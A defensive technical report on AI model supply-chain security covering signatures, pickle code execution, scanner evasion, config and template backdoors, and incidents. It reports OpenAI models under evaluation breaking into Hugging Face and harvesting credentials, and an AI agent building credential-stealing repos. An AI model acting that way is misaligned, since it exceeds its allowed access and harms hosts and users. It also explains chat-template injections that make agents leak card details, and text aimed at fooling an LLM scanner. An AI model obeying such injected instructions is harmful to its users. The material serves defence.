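Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in NGC, and the models' pages show a "Signed" badge. One of Nvidia's illustrations shows the badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Nvidia's signature lets an importer confirm that the copy is the one Nvidia published, but not that it matches what Meta released.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle automatically signs each upload using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This would probably produce far more signed models than asking every publisher to learn a new tool. However, anyone who stole a publisher's Kaggle login would also get a valid signature on their uploads. The case study calls the work an integration in one place and an experiment in another, so it is hard to tell how many ordinary uploads have signatures.

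On Hugging Face, a publisher can add an OMS bundle to the repo as a file. The hub also supports an older method, signing individual commits with a personal key. The interview study by Jiang and colleagues, cited earlier, also found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repos, or 0.21 percent. Only two verified organisations had any signed commits. Schorlemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, found that Hugging Face didn't expose its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the hub's display to tell whether a signature was valid.

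Those figures are old and don't include OMS signatures, and there seems to be no comparable count for 2026. In April 2025 Red Hat was still describing built-in support on hubs like Hugging Face as hypothetical. Anyone importing a model from a small publisher there should expect no signature and expect to ask for digests instead.

### Converted copies

A signature on the original model can't cover a quantised conversion of it, which is what many people run. The person who made the conversion can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who plants a backdoor during conversion can also give the result a valid signature.

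Repeating the conversion and comparing digests would be a convincing check. Liu and Tsai took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, left out two that had no GGUF weights, and found that none of the other 198 recorded enough information to do this. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data, which guides the rounding, were available in principle. But none of the repositories recorded the full build environment, such as the processor type and the compiler's arithmetic settings.

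A mismatch between two quantised files made from the same model doesn't prove tampering, because different builds of the quantisation program can produce different output. Some builds compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others also round after the multiplication. The resulting tiny differences can slightly change the step sizes used in quantisation, and therefore the contents of the file.

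The problem looks solvable, at least for recent conversions. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, and the model cards gave enough information for only one. After they supplied the right arithmetic setting and the precision used for each part of the model, seven matched bit for bit on x86 processors, the kind in most servers. Turning off the one-step arithmetic also made the outputs from their two test machines agree, with almost no loss of quality. Until converters routinely publish these details, an importer with the necessary hardware is better off verifying the original and converting it in-house.

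### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had entered its production systems through a malicious dataset. This gave importers reason to wonder whether the hub's own copies were still genuine. OpenAI models under evaluation caused the intrusion. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in the hub's data-processing software to run code on one of its machines. The intruder then collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

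The first disclosure reported no evidence of tampering with public models and said Hugging Face had verified that its own software packages were clean. A fuller account followed on 27 July. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the intruder accessed the contents of five customer datasets, and no other public models, datasets or packages were affected.

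*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the intruder reached a small set of source-code repositories, obtained write permissions and read a store containing 136 keys. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that shipped, and no database writes from the machines it examined. These findings are reassuring, and the company was in a good position to tell whether the intruder had used the write permissions, but outsiders had to rely on its logs and its reading of them.

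Importers could partly check for themselves whether the intruder had changed a model's files. The intruder entered the production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off access on the 13th. An importer who had recorded the model's digests before the intrusion could download the same commit again and compare. If the digests matched, the intruder had left no lasting change in those files. If the model was signed, the importer could verify the signature without an earlier record. Someone who first downloaded an unsigned model that weekend would have had to ask the publisher for digests. They should have compared those with the copy already on disk, because a fresh download wouldn't reveal a file that an intruder had altered for a few hours and then restored.

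Nobody outside the company could do this for millions of models. But a few dozen large publishers would have provided useful independent evidence by comparing their repositories with their own master copies and announcing the results. There is a precedent for checking on that scale. Kalu and Davis recall that after a 2013 break-in, RubyGems.org, a hub for Ruby code, rebuilt its service and verified its packages.

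An earlier weakness at Hugging Face involved its conversion bot, a service that turned pickle files into safetensors and proposed the result to the model's owner. HiddenLayer showed in 2024 that a malicious pickle file could run code inside the service and steal the bot's credentials. An attacker could then have proposed altered weights to other repositories under the bot's name. This was a demonstration, and owners would still have had to accept the changes, but an owner used to routine proposals from an official bot would have had little reason to inspect one closely. If the owner had signed the earlier release, the new weights would have failed verification until the owner signed them.

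### Which measure catches which attack

| Attack | Pinned commit | Digests from a separate channel | Signature from the expected identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A mirror serves altered files | May miss it if the download program relies on the mirror's labels | Detects it | Detects it |
| An intruder breaks into the hub | Keeps out new commits but may miss changes to stored files | Detects it | Detects it, unless the hub signs for its publishers |
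| A thief uses the publisher's login | Protects importers who pinned an earlier commit | Detects it if the thief can't tamper with the channel | Detects it if signing needs a different key or login |
| The publisher is dishonest | No protection | No protection | No protection, but a record of who signed |

An old release keeps its valid signature even after the publisher has fixed a fault in it. A mirror could therefore serve the faulty version, through neglect or on purpose, and the files would still verify. Comparing them with the digests of the intended version would reveal the substitution, so a pin, recorded digests and a signature are worth using together where all three are available.

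### Replacing a signing method

Signatures are useful only while nobody can forge them. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the two companies announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies didn't name the algorithms, so it is unknown whether model signatures are affected. They said the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

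*Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore, for example, can sign a model's digest with ECDSA, a widely used method. The companies haven't said whether the weaknesses affect ECDSA, but a large enough quantum computer could break it either way, so publishers who use it will eventually need a replacement.

If attackers learned to forge a particular kind of signature, they could alter a model, write a new manifest and sign it as the publisher. Importers would also have to doubt older signatures of that kind, since they couldn't tell forged ones from genuine ones. Publishers would need to sign their models again using another method.

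Switching to a new signature method need not be much work for the publisher. The signature covers a short manifest, so the publisher of a 40 GB model only has to re-sign a small text file, provided the digest method is still sound. OMS already accepts several kinds of keys and certificates. It takes longer to update every program that verifies signatures, including those on machines without a network connection, and to make sure they stop accepting the old kind. An organisation whose verification software has one method built in could be unable to switch for months.

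Importers can verify signatures now and store the files' digests in their own records. If the signing method later fails, they can still compare files with those digests.

### A valid signature on a bad model

CoSAI states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. The faulty chat template that broke tool calls in Kimi K2 came from Moonshot AI itself, so a signature on that release would have verified. A model with a backdoor planted before signing would also pass verification.

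An honest publisher can also sign a model that somebody else has altered. CoSAI warns that an insider could change the files between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing them both when training ends and when they are published. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) observe in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on an ordinary hub currently indicates whether an upload matches what its developers meant to train. In the best-known example from conventional software, intruders inserted their code into a SolarWinds update before the company signed it, and thousands of customers then installed the update with a genuine signature. CoSAI mistakenly mentions this attack as a case of leaked signing keys.

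A publisher can also sign other claims, such as a test score or an attestation about how it trained the model. The signature ties the claim to the publisher but doesn't make it true. CoSAI suggests that importers put less trust in a signer whose claim turns out to be false, but this does little to help those who have already run the model.

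## Opening weight files without running hidden code

A weights file in pickle format can run a program on the computer that opens it, even if the file is correctly signed. Hugging Face created the safetensors format to prevent this.

### How pickle runs code

Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects. To handle nearly any object a programmer might define, it saves instructions for building the object. Python loads the file by following these instructions one at a time, keeping unfinished pieces on a stack with the latest on top. Whatever is on top at the end is the loaded object.

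Most instructions are routine, such as putting a number on the stack. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the three kinds that matter for security. Import instructions fetch a function by name from the Python libraries on the machine. Invoke instructions call that function with arguments from the file. Alter instructions change an existing object, possibly one unrelated to the model.

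Honest models need these instructions too. To rebuild an array of weights, a file might tell Python to:

1. Import the library's function for rebuilding arrays.
2. Put the array's shape and the location of its data on the stack.
3. Call the function with those arguments.
4. Attach the finished array to the model.

The format doesn't restrict which function step 1 can import. An attacker can name a function that passes commands to the operating system, and supply a command in place of the array's shape. Python then runs the command at step 3, with all the permissions of the person loading the model. The rest of the file can contain a working model, so the person may not notice anything wrong. The Python documentation's *pickle* page prominently warns that the module is not secure and that people should open only data they trust.

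### The safetensors format

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes a much simpler file, with no instruction for calling a function. The first 8 bytes give the length of a header. The header is plain text in a fixed format, and lists each array of weights with its name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. The rest of the file contains the weights. For example, a 1 × 16 × 256 array of 16-bit numbers has 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, so it ends 8,192 bytes after it starts.

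Hugging Face's loader rejects headers over 100 MB because they could tie up the machine. It also rejects arrays whose positions overlap. The arrays must fill the data section without gaps, because somebody could use a gap to make one file pass for two different types. The format also forbids duplicate names, although Hugging Face warns that other programs may not enforce this rule. The loader is simple enough to be short, which leaves fewer places for mistakes. According to the documentation, it has about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for the library behind H5, an older format.

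The loader doesn't check the values of the weights. They can include infinities that make the model fail, or encode a backdoor that somebody trained into it. Mithril Security's edited GPT-J would have misidentified the first man on the Moon whichever file format it was saved in.

Safetensors also doesn't protect against other files in the repo, such as custom Python code or a chat template. Some of those files may be pickles. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file, which records the training settings and isn't needed to run the model.

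### How many models still use pickle

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9 percent contained pickle files. Many offered no other format, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded models.

Qin and colleagues looked at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. They found pickle files in 929 of the 10,023, or 9.3 percent. The publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular of the files had 7.2 million downloads a month.

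The 45 and 9 percent figures for pickle use, taken a year apart, are not directly comparable. The first count relied on file extensions and included old models, which people still download in large numbers. The second covered only new repos and excluded 580 files that had a suspicious extension but didn't need pickle. Still, publishers of new models have largely moved to safetensors, which is now the hub's default according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The company is also working with the developers of PyTorch, the most common library for building models, to let PyTorch itself save models as safetensors. PyTorch currently uses pickle by default.

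An importer will seldom need the pickle format for a recent language model, but may have no alternative for an established model that recognises speech or objects in images.

### Four ways to open a model

The safetensors version is the best choice if the publisher offers one. Publishers often leave the old pickle file beside it for older software. The importer should download only the safetensors weights and the supporting files the model needs, so that a program can't fall back on the pickle file.

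If the publisher offers only a pickle file, the importer can convert it once to safetensors on an isolated machine with no network connection and no passwords or keys on it. The importer then copies out the new file, wipes the machine and records the digests of both versions. Hidden code may still run when the machine opens the pickle file, but it can't steal credentials or send data out. HiddenLayer's attack on Hugging Face's conversion bot worked because the service doing the conversion held a valuable credential. Hidden code could also alter the weights during the conversion, but this leaves the importer no worse off, because whoever planted the code could have altered the weights before uploading them.

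The third choice is PyTorch's restricted loading option, `weights_only`. It reads the pickle file but permits only a short list of functions, and stops if the file refers to any other. It has been the default since PyTorch 2.6.

Restricted loading has had serious flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier an attacker could run commands on the machine even with the option on. Version 2.6.0 fixed this. Another flaw followed in January 2026. A malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory, possibly letting the attacker run code. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) rates it 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* gives 2.10.0 as the first safe version. Anyone who relies on restricted loading needs at least that version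 and should expect to update again. Using restricted loading on the isolated machine is also sensible, because an attacker would then have to defeat both.

Some libraries turn the option off automatically. Flair, a text-processing library, does so inside its loading function because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. Nvidia's NeMo does the same. PyTorch's default doesn't protect someone who loads a model through one of these libraries, so it is worth searching the library's code for `weights_only=False`.

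Such incompatibilities are fairly common. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 of the most popular repositories that had only pickle files, and 219 (15.4 percent) contained at least one file that restricted loading would reject. A user can add functions to the permitted list, but has to work out alone which ones are safe.

### A separate policy for each library

PickleBall, the fourth choice, works out the permitted list automatically. It reads the source code of the library that produced the model, starting with the definition of the model's class. From there it finds the types of object the model can contain and the functions needed to rebuild them, and these become the permitted list for that library. While a model loads, PickleBall replaces anything not on the list with an inert placeholder, and it blocks any later use of that placeholder. A model can therefore load if the only forbidden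 items are leftover training records that it never uses.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall and restricted loading on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. They counted a benign model as loaded only if it also gave the same output as without protection. Of the benign models, 201 (79.8 percent) loaded with PickleBall and 157 (62.3 percent) with restricted loading. Both methods blocked all 84 malicious models.

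The 95 benign models that restricted loading blocked all came from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote (for speech) and two versions of YOLO (for finding objects in images). PickleBall loaded 46 of them. It loaded 17 of the 18 flair models but only 19 of the 63 YOLO models, partly because the YOLO files use different names for the same component.

PickleBall's perfect score against the 84 malicious models is less impressive than it sounds. Earlier scanners had found 82 of them, so hardly any of the attackers were trying to evade PickleBall, and Qin and colleagues later inspected one of the 84 and concluded that it was harmless. An attacker might also do damage by combining permitted functions, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

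PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to produce a policy, but the researchers first had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand. That effort may be worthwhile for an organisation that regularly imports models from the same library. For a single model, converting it on an isolated machine is probably easier.

### How scanners decide

A scanner looks for signs of malicious content, usually without loading the model. Most pickle scanners check the functions that a file imports against a list. ModelScan uses a list of forbidden functions, so it misses any harmful function missing from the list. Fickling uses a list of permitted functions and flags everything else, including many functions that ordinary models need. Picklescan, which Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list and leaves users to judge any function that is on neither.

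ModelTracer instead loads the model and monitors its calls to the operating system, such as those to start another program or connect to a network. This requires an isolated machine, because any malicious code will run.

Listing functions as safe or dangerous is unreliable because the same function can be harmless in one file and harmful in another. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. YOLO models use it to reconstruct the component that detects objects, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function without naming that function directly. A scanner will therefore misjudge some files whether it lists `getattr` as safe or dangerous.

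Qin and colleagues surveyed popular new repos and found 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". They inspected each by hand, and all were harmless. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` in the normal way. Another 2,998 files, about a third of those with a scan result, had the label "caution".

The scanner DITTO tries to take context into account. It follows the file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and records where each imported function came from and what the file does with it. It then discards the routine steps, which shortens the record by almost 90 percent on average, and gives the rest to a language model to judge. The language model should call a file benign if it uses `getattr` to look up part of a detection component, but not if it uses `getattr` to run a system command.

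### Incomplete lists, odd containers and broken files

In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) systematically searched four scanners for gaps and found three kinds. The scanners were ModelScan, Picklescan, Hugging Face's online version of Picklescan, and Protect AI's online scanner.

The first problem is that the scanners' lists of dangerous functions are incomplete. Many ordinary functions in Python and its popular libraries can run commands or read or write files if called in the right way. The researchers identified 133 that an attacker could exploit. Protect AI's scanner missed 89 percent of them, and the other three scanners missed nearly all.

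The second is unusual containers. A pickle file often sits inside an archive, and machine-learning libraries can open more kinds of archive than scanners can. Liu and colleagues found 22 routes by which five common libraries load pickle data. They tested each route with an obvious attack that all four scanners would have caught in a plain file. All four missed it on 19 of the 22 routes.

The third is malformed files, which can make a scanner stop with an error before it reaches the harmful part. Seven of the nine faults the researchers tried got past every scanner.

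Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the affected companies and developers, and Protect AI upgraded its scanner, so the exact percentages are out of date. But attackers have exploited the same kinds of gaps.

Early in 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub hadn't flagged, and named the technique nullifAI. Both models used an unusual archive format and contained a broken pickle file. The harmful instructions came before the fault in the file, and opened a connection that gave the attacker control of the machine.

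To see why the fault mattered, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle file that wrote some text to disk, and a damaged copy of it. Picklescan warned about the intact file but only reported an error on the damaged one, because it looked for dangerous functions only after confirming that a file was valid. Python wrote the text to disk in both cases, because it runs each instruction as it reads it and had already run the earlier ones when it reached the fault. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to handle broken files.

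The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026, with a 10.2 KB weights file, used an old container format that PyTorch can still open but no longer saves. The attacker's command was readable as plain text in the file, yet the model was online for three days before halaali198 reported it, and every scanner on its page either showed "No issue" or was still waiting to run. Liu and colleagues had described this gap the year before, and halaali198 knew of no earlier attack that had used it.

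### Three tests of accuracy

Three groups of researchers have measured how often these tools miss malicious models and how often they wrongly flag benign ones. In the table, each pair of figures gives the misses first and the false alarms second. For the two loaders, a false alarm means that the loader refused a benign model.

| Tool | PickleBall test (84 malicious, 252 benign) | ShadowPickle test (3,000 malicious, 3,000 benign) | DITTO test (92 malicious, 959 benign) |
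| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 10.7%, 6.3% | 100%, 0% | 8.4%, 4.9% |
| Picklescan | Not tested | 100%, 0% | 0%, 28.7% |
| Fickling | Not tested | 0%, 94.5% | 1.2%, 99.5% |
| ModelTracer | 47.6%, 0% | 10.6%, 0% | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 0%, 0.7% |
| Restricted loading | 0%, 37.7% | 32.0%, 1.8% | Not tested |
| PickleBall | 0%, 20.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

For the middle column, *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) inserted malicious code into each of 1,000 popular models in three different ways. All three rely on the victim also installing a package or downloading an extra file, which model cards often ask people to do. In one variant, the extra package replaces a standard Python component that scanners and restricted loading both permit. Restricted loading stopped only 39 of the 1,000 models in that variant. It stopped all 2,000 models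 in the other two variants, so victims would have to turn it off first for those attacks to work.

The researchers designed these attacks to get past scanners, which partly explains why Picklescan missed all 3,000 here and none in the DITTO test. The two groups may also have counted differently. Hugging Face's version of Picklescan marked examples of two of the three ShadowPickle variants as suspicious because they used functions it didn't recognise. Ignoring such warnings will give an importer results closer to the middle column, while acting on all of them will bring the false alarms in the right-hand column.

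ModelTracer's results vary because it doesn't treat reading or writing files as a sign of malice. It does badly on a collection in which many of the attacks only read or write files.

DITTO has the best figures in the table, but its own developers built the test. They also left out files that a scanner failed to process, which makes ModelScan in particular look better, because it processed only 79.3 percent of the files. DITTO processed them all, but took about 4 seconds per file, while the others took a fraction of a second. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model that does the judging. The researchers used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the main test. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file telling the language model to ignore the danger. The attack failed when Qin and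 colleagues tried it, but they describe only one preliminary case.

Pradhan and colleagues also tested 67 examples of older attacks, most of them from Liu and colleagues' work. Picklescan detected 14 and ModelScan detected one, while restricted loading blocked all 67. Opening a pickle file with restrictions is therefore better protection than scanning it, as long as the importer installs nothing extra at the publisher's request.

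### Why most alarms are false

Even a scanner much better than most of these scanners would raise mostly false alarms, because malicious models are rare. Suppose 100 of a hub's 1,000,000 repos are malicious. A scanner that catches 95 percent of the malicious repos and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clean ones would flag 95 malicious repos and 9,999 clean ones.

- Real alarms: 95% of 100 = 95
- False alarms: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
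- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.94%

So more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false, although the scanner is right about 99 percent of the repos.

The measured error rates come from tests on pickle files, and a pickle scanner has nothing to flag in a repo without any. For a fairer calculation, suppose that 93,000 of the million repos contain pickle, the share that Qin and colleagues found among popular new ones, and that these include all 100 malicious repos. If each has one pickle file, the error rates from the DITTO test give:

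| Scanner | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picklescan | 100 | 26,662 | 0.4% |
| ModelScan | 92 | 4,552 | 2.0% |
| DITTO | 100 | 650 | 13% |

Cutting false alarms matters far more here than catching the last few malicious models. The real-alarm column is optimistic, though, because a scanner that misses none of 92 malicious files could easily have a true miss rate of 3 percent, and because attackers adapt. If all 100 malicious models used the ShadowPickle methods, and Picklescan performed as it did in that test, it would raise no real alarms.

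The share of alarms that are real also depends on which repos the importer scans. Suppose 1 in 100 repos is malicious among those uploaded by day-old accounts under famous model names. In 10,000 of these repos, the scanner from the first example would raise 95 real alarms and 99 false ones, so about half the alarms would be real. An alarm on an upload like Open-OSS/privacy-filter therefore deserves much more weight than the same alarm on a YOLO model that a known laboratory published years ago.

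A clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In the first example, the scanner passes 989,906 repos, of which five are malicious, or about 1 in 198,000. But the risk was already only 1 in 10,000 before the scan, and the five that got through were likely made by more careful attackers.

### What to do with an alarm

Because most alarms are false, people learn to ignore them. Liu and colleagues call this a "cry wolf" effect, and point out that even users who do read the warnings often can't judge them, because many of the harmful functions have innocent names. An organisation can avoid most of the problem by not accepting pickle files unless somebody has a specific reason to need one. When an alarm does come up, the importer can work through it like this:

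1. Leave the file unopened. If someone has already loaded it, disconnect the machine and investigate it as a possible break-in.
2. Find out which file caused the alarm and whether the model needs it. If a safetensors version exists, use that, but still ask why the other file looks suspicious. A publisher who hid code in one file may have tampered with the rest.
3. Look up the flagged function in the source code of the library that made the model. A YOLO model has a reason to use `getattr`. No model needs to open a network connection in order to rebuild its weights.
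4. Check that the file is a plausible size and in the format that the library normally saves.
5. If the alarm still has no explanation, ask the publisher for a safetensors version, convert the file on an isolated machine, or choose another model.

The importer should also treat the scan statuses "queued", "error" and "unsupported" as alarms. That rule would have required a closer look at the fake Qwen2 model and the nullifAI models, at least where the hub displayed an error or an unfinished scan.

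Even when a scanner correctly flags a model as unsafe, the hub may not block the download. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository that Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe but that anyone could still download in May 2026. When Ali loaded its adapter weights, stored in pickle files, under observation, they ran commands to identify the machine and its user, read system files, collected environment variables (settings that often include passwords and access keys) and connected to outside servers. An automated download program would have fetched these files unless somebody had set it to check the scan result first.

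## Checking the code, settings and chat templates shipped with the weights

An importer who has opened the weights safely still has to check the repo's code, settings and chat template, which a pickle scanner doesn't cover. Python files can run commands on the importer's computer, a configuration setting can make the library fetch code from somewhere else, and a chat template can add instructions to a conversation without the user's knowledge.

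### Custom code and the trust_remote_code switch

Publishers use the `auto_map` setting in config.json to pair each part of a Transformers model that needs custom code with the Python file in the repo that defines it. In Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, the configuration can similarly name a file containing a custom pipeline, which is the code that connects the model's parts.

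The trust_remote_code switch, which is off by default, is meant to make somebody review this code before it runs. If a repo needs custom code, the library stops with an error that gives the file's address so the user can inspect it. There is no intermediate setting that runs the code with restrictions.

The check is therefore to read the code before running it. The Python files in the copy of Kimi K2.7 Code described earlier are 14 to 79 kB, so the longest probably has about 2,000 lines. Code that defines a model mostly does arithmetic on arrays, so there is no obvious reason for it to contact a server, start another program, read passwords or decode long strings of unreadable text. The reader also has to follow the imports, since a harmless-looking file can load another from the repo.

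An importer with nobody to review the publisher's code should choose a model that works with `trust_remote_code` turned off. The Transformers library sometimes adds built-in support for a model's architecture after the model is released, so it is worth trying a newer version before accepting the publisher's code.

### Credential-stealing repos built by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, a credential-stealing program disguised as an adapted version of a small Meta model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. The `auto_map` setting pointed to the attacker's Python files, which would run before the Transformers library read any weights. Two pickle files contained the same program, and the chat template also tried to run commands. PyTorch's restricted loading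 blocks these pickle files. Transformers processes the template in a restricted environment, which blocks the commands, but some inference servers (programs that run models for other software) do not.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the repo. The agent was ARTEX, a tool for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the data-stealing program ran on the agent's own machine and sent what it found to Hugging Face, exposing the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

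Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published mistral-7b-utterance. This repo had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Checking the file sizes would have revealed that the weights were missing, but an attacker could easily add someone else's genuine weights.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repos the same day, and JFrog found no data from a real victim. The malware sent the data it stole to a Hugging Face repo, so a firewall that allowed all traffic to the hub wouldn't have stopped it. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from the hub but not upload to it.

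### Flaws that let code run with the switch off

In June 2026, Pluto Security, the company that later traced the fake Qwen2 repos, disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious configuration run code even with trust_remote_code off. Pluto's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces the flaw to how the library handles kernels, which are fast versions of a model's calculations. Hugging Face hosts some kernels in their own repos. Transformers copied nearly every setting from config.json into its internal state, including one that selects the kernel. An attacker could set it to the name of their own repo, and the library would download and run that repo's Python code without a warning.

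The model's repo didn't need to contain any Python, so an importer who searched it for code would have found nothing. The only sign was one line in the configuration that set `_attn_implementation_internal`. Pluto advises searching previously downloaded config.json files for this setting.

According to Pluto, the flaw affects Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only if the optional kernels package is installed. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's narrower range is probably right, because Pluto identifies the change that introduced the flaw, but users of older versions should update either way.

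Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions before the fix. That greatly overstates how many machines were exposed, since the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. The slow warning is more worrying. Hugging Face released the fix ten days after Pluto's report, but mentioned it only in a brief release note that gave no severity. The official vulnerability record appeared 81 days later, when vulnerable versions still made up about 23 percent of weekly downloads.

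In July, Zafran, another security company, published details of flaws in Diffusers. As Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger*, the library checked for custom code while downloading a model but loaded the code in a later step. Anything the check missed could run without permission. This happened in several ways:

- **An unexpected file name.** If the user hadn't specified a custom pipeline, a programming slip made the loading step look for a file called None.py. The check ignored that file.
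- **A change between two requests.** The library fetched and checked the configuration, then fetched the other files separately. In Zafran's tests, an attacker had about 0.3 seconds to alter the repo in between. That would rarely work against a chosen victim, but someone who repeatedly changed and restored a popular repo could catch a few of its many downloaders.
- **A copy on disk.** The check was part of the download step, so loading a model from a local folder skipped it.

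Pinning a commit prevents the second attack, because both requests then return the same version, but it doesn't help if None.py is in the pinned commit. The third problem affected organisations that keep internal copies of models, which is otherwise a sensible precaution. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) advises anyone who can't update to search local copies for unexpected Python files.

Diffusers 0.38.0, released at the end of April, moved the check to the point where the library loads code. Earlier versions remain vulnerable. Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in Transformers that affects people who have turned the switch on. In some cases, the library fetches a newer version of the code than it first looked up, and runs it after printing only a warning. Hugging Face has acknowledged this flaw. Pinning the code as well as the model avoids it.

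Pluto's advice to treat loading any model as running code seems right, given these flaws and the earlier ones in PyTorch's restricted loading. An isolated machine, like the one for converting pickle files, also helps. Transformers couldn't have fetched the attacker's kernel without a network connection, and the code in None.py would have run, but there would have been nothing there to steal.

### How a template adds text the user never sees

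A chat template, usually written in a language called Jinja, runs every time the model answers. It can test what the user wrote and add text accordingly. Suppose a cookery company wants its recipes in metric units:

| The user types | The template adds |
| --- | --- |
| Suggest a name for my cat | Nothing |
| Find me a recipe for pancakes | Give all quantities in grams. |

The model receives the extra sentence as part of its instructions, but the chat window shows only the user's message and the answer. Someone who asks for a pancake recipe gets one in grams and may assume that the model always writes recipes that way. Questions without the word "recipe" would never reveal the rule, because the model receives the same text as it would from the original template.

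An attacker can use the same mechanism to add a harmful instruction. Comparing the weights with the original developer's won't detect this, because the weights are unchanged. Restricting the template's access to the operating system won't prevent it either, because the template only needs to add text. That restriction protects against templates that run commands, which a researcher showed was possible in 2024 through llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models. Its developers fixed that flaw.

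Pillar Security, an AI security company, demonstrated the attack in July 2025. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes a version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini with an altered chat template. The model inserted a malicious script when a user asked for a web page and otherwise behaved normally.

Fogel also found that an importer could read a clean template on Hugging Face and download a different one. A GGUF repo often contains several quantised versions of a model, each with its own template, but Hugging Face's page displayed only the first file's template, so an attacker could leave that one clean and alter the others. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue rather than a vulnerability, and planned no immediate change. LM Studio, whose program runs GGUF models on personal computers, replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

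### Tests on 18 models

Pillar then worked with researchers at Fujitsu to measure how reliably models follow such additions. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the original or the altered template and with or without a trigger phrase. When the trigger phrase "please answer precisely" appeared, the altered template instructed the model to give plausible wrong answers.

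With the original template and no trigger phrase, the models answered about 90 percent of questions correctly on average. The altered template alone or the trigger phrase alone changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but together they reduced it to 15 percent. The wrong answers sounded confident. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

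In a second test, the altered template told the models to include an attacker's web link. They put a visible link in 90 percent of answers, a link hidden in page code in 81 percent, and an encoded link in 67 percent. None of the models produced the link under the other conditions.

The researchers repeated the tests on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model, and the results differed by less than 5 percent on average. They used only three models in this comparison, although the abstract presents the findings as holding for 18 models and four engines. The result probably extends to the other models, because an engine applies the template before the model runs.

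AI agents can do more damage than chatbots because they act on what they read. In one demonstration, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials with the trigger, then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, attacks using the altered template succeeded in 61 percent of attempts with one model, 69 percent with another and 19 percent with a third. The third model often continued with the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, so its lower figure may not mean that it was resisting the attack.

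Common defences against malicious instructions did little because they deal with text from users, web pages and emails, while the template's text reaches the model as part of its own instructions. On another set of tasks, one defence reduced the attack's success rate against one model from 83 to 36 percent, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate work.

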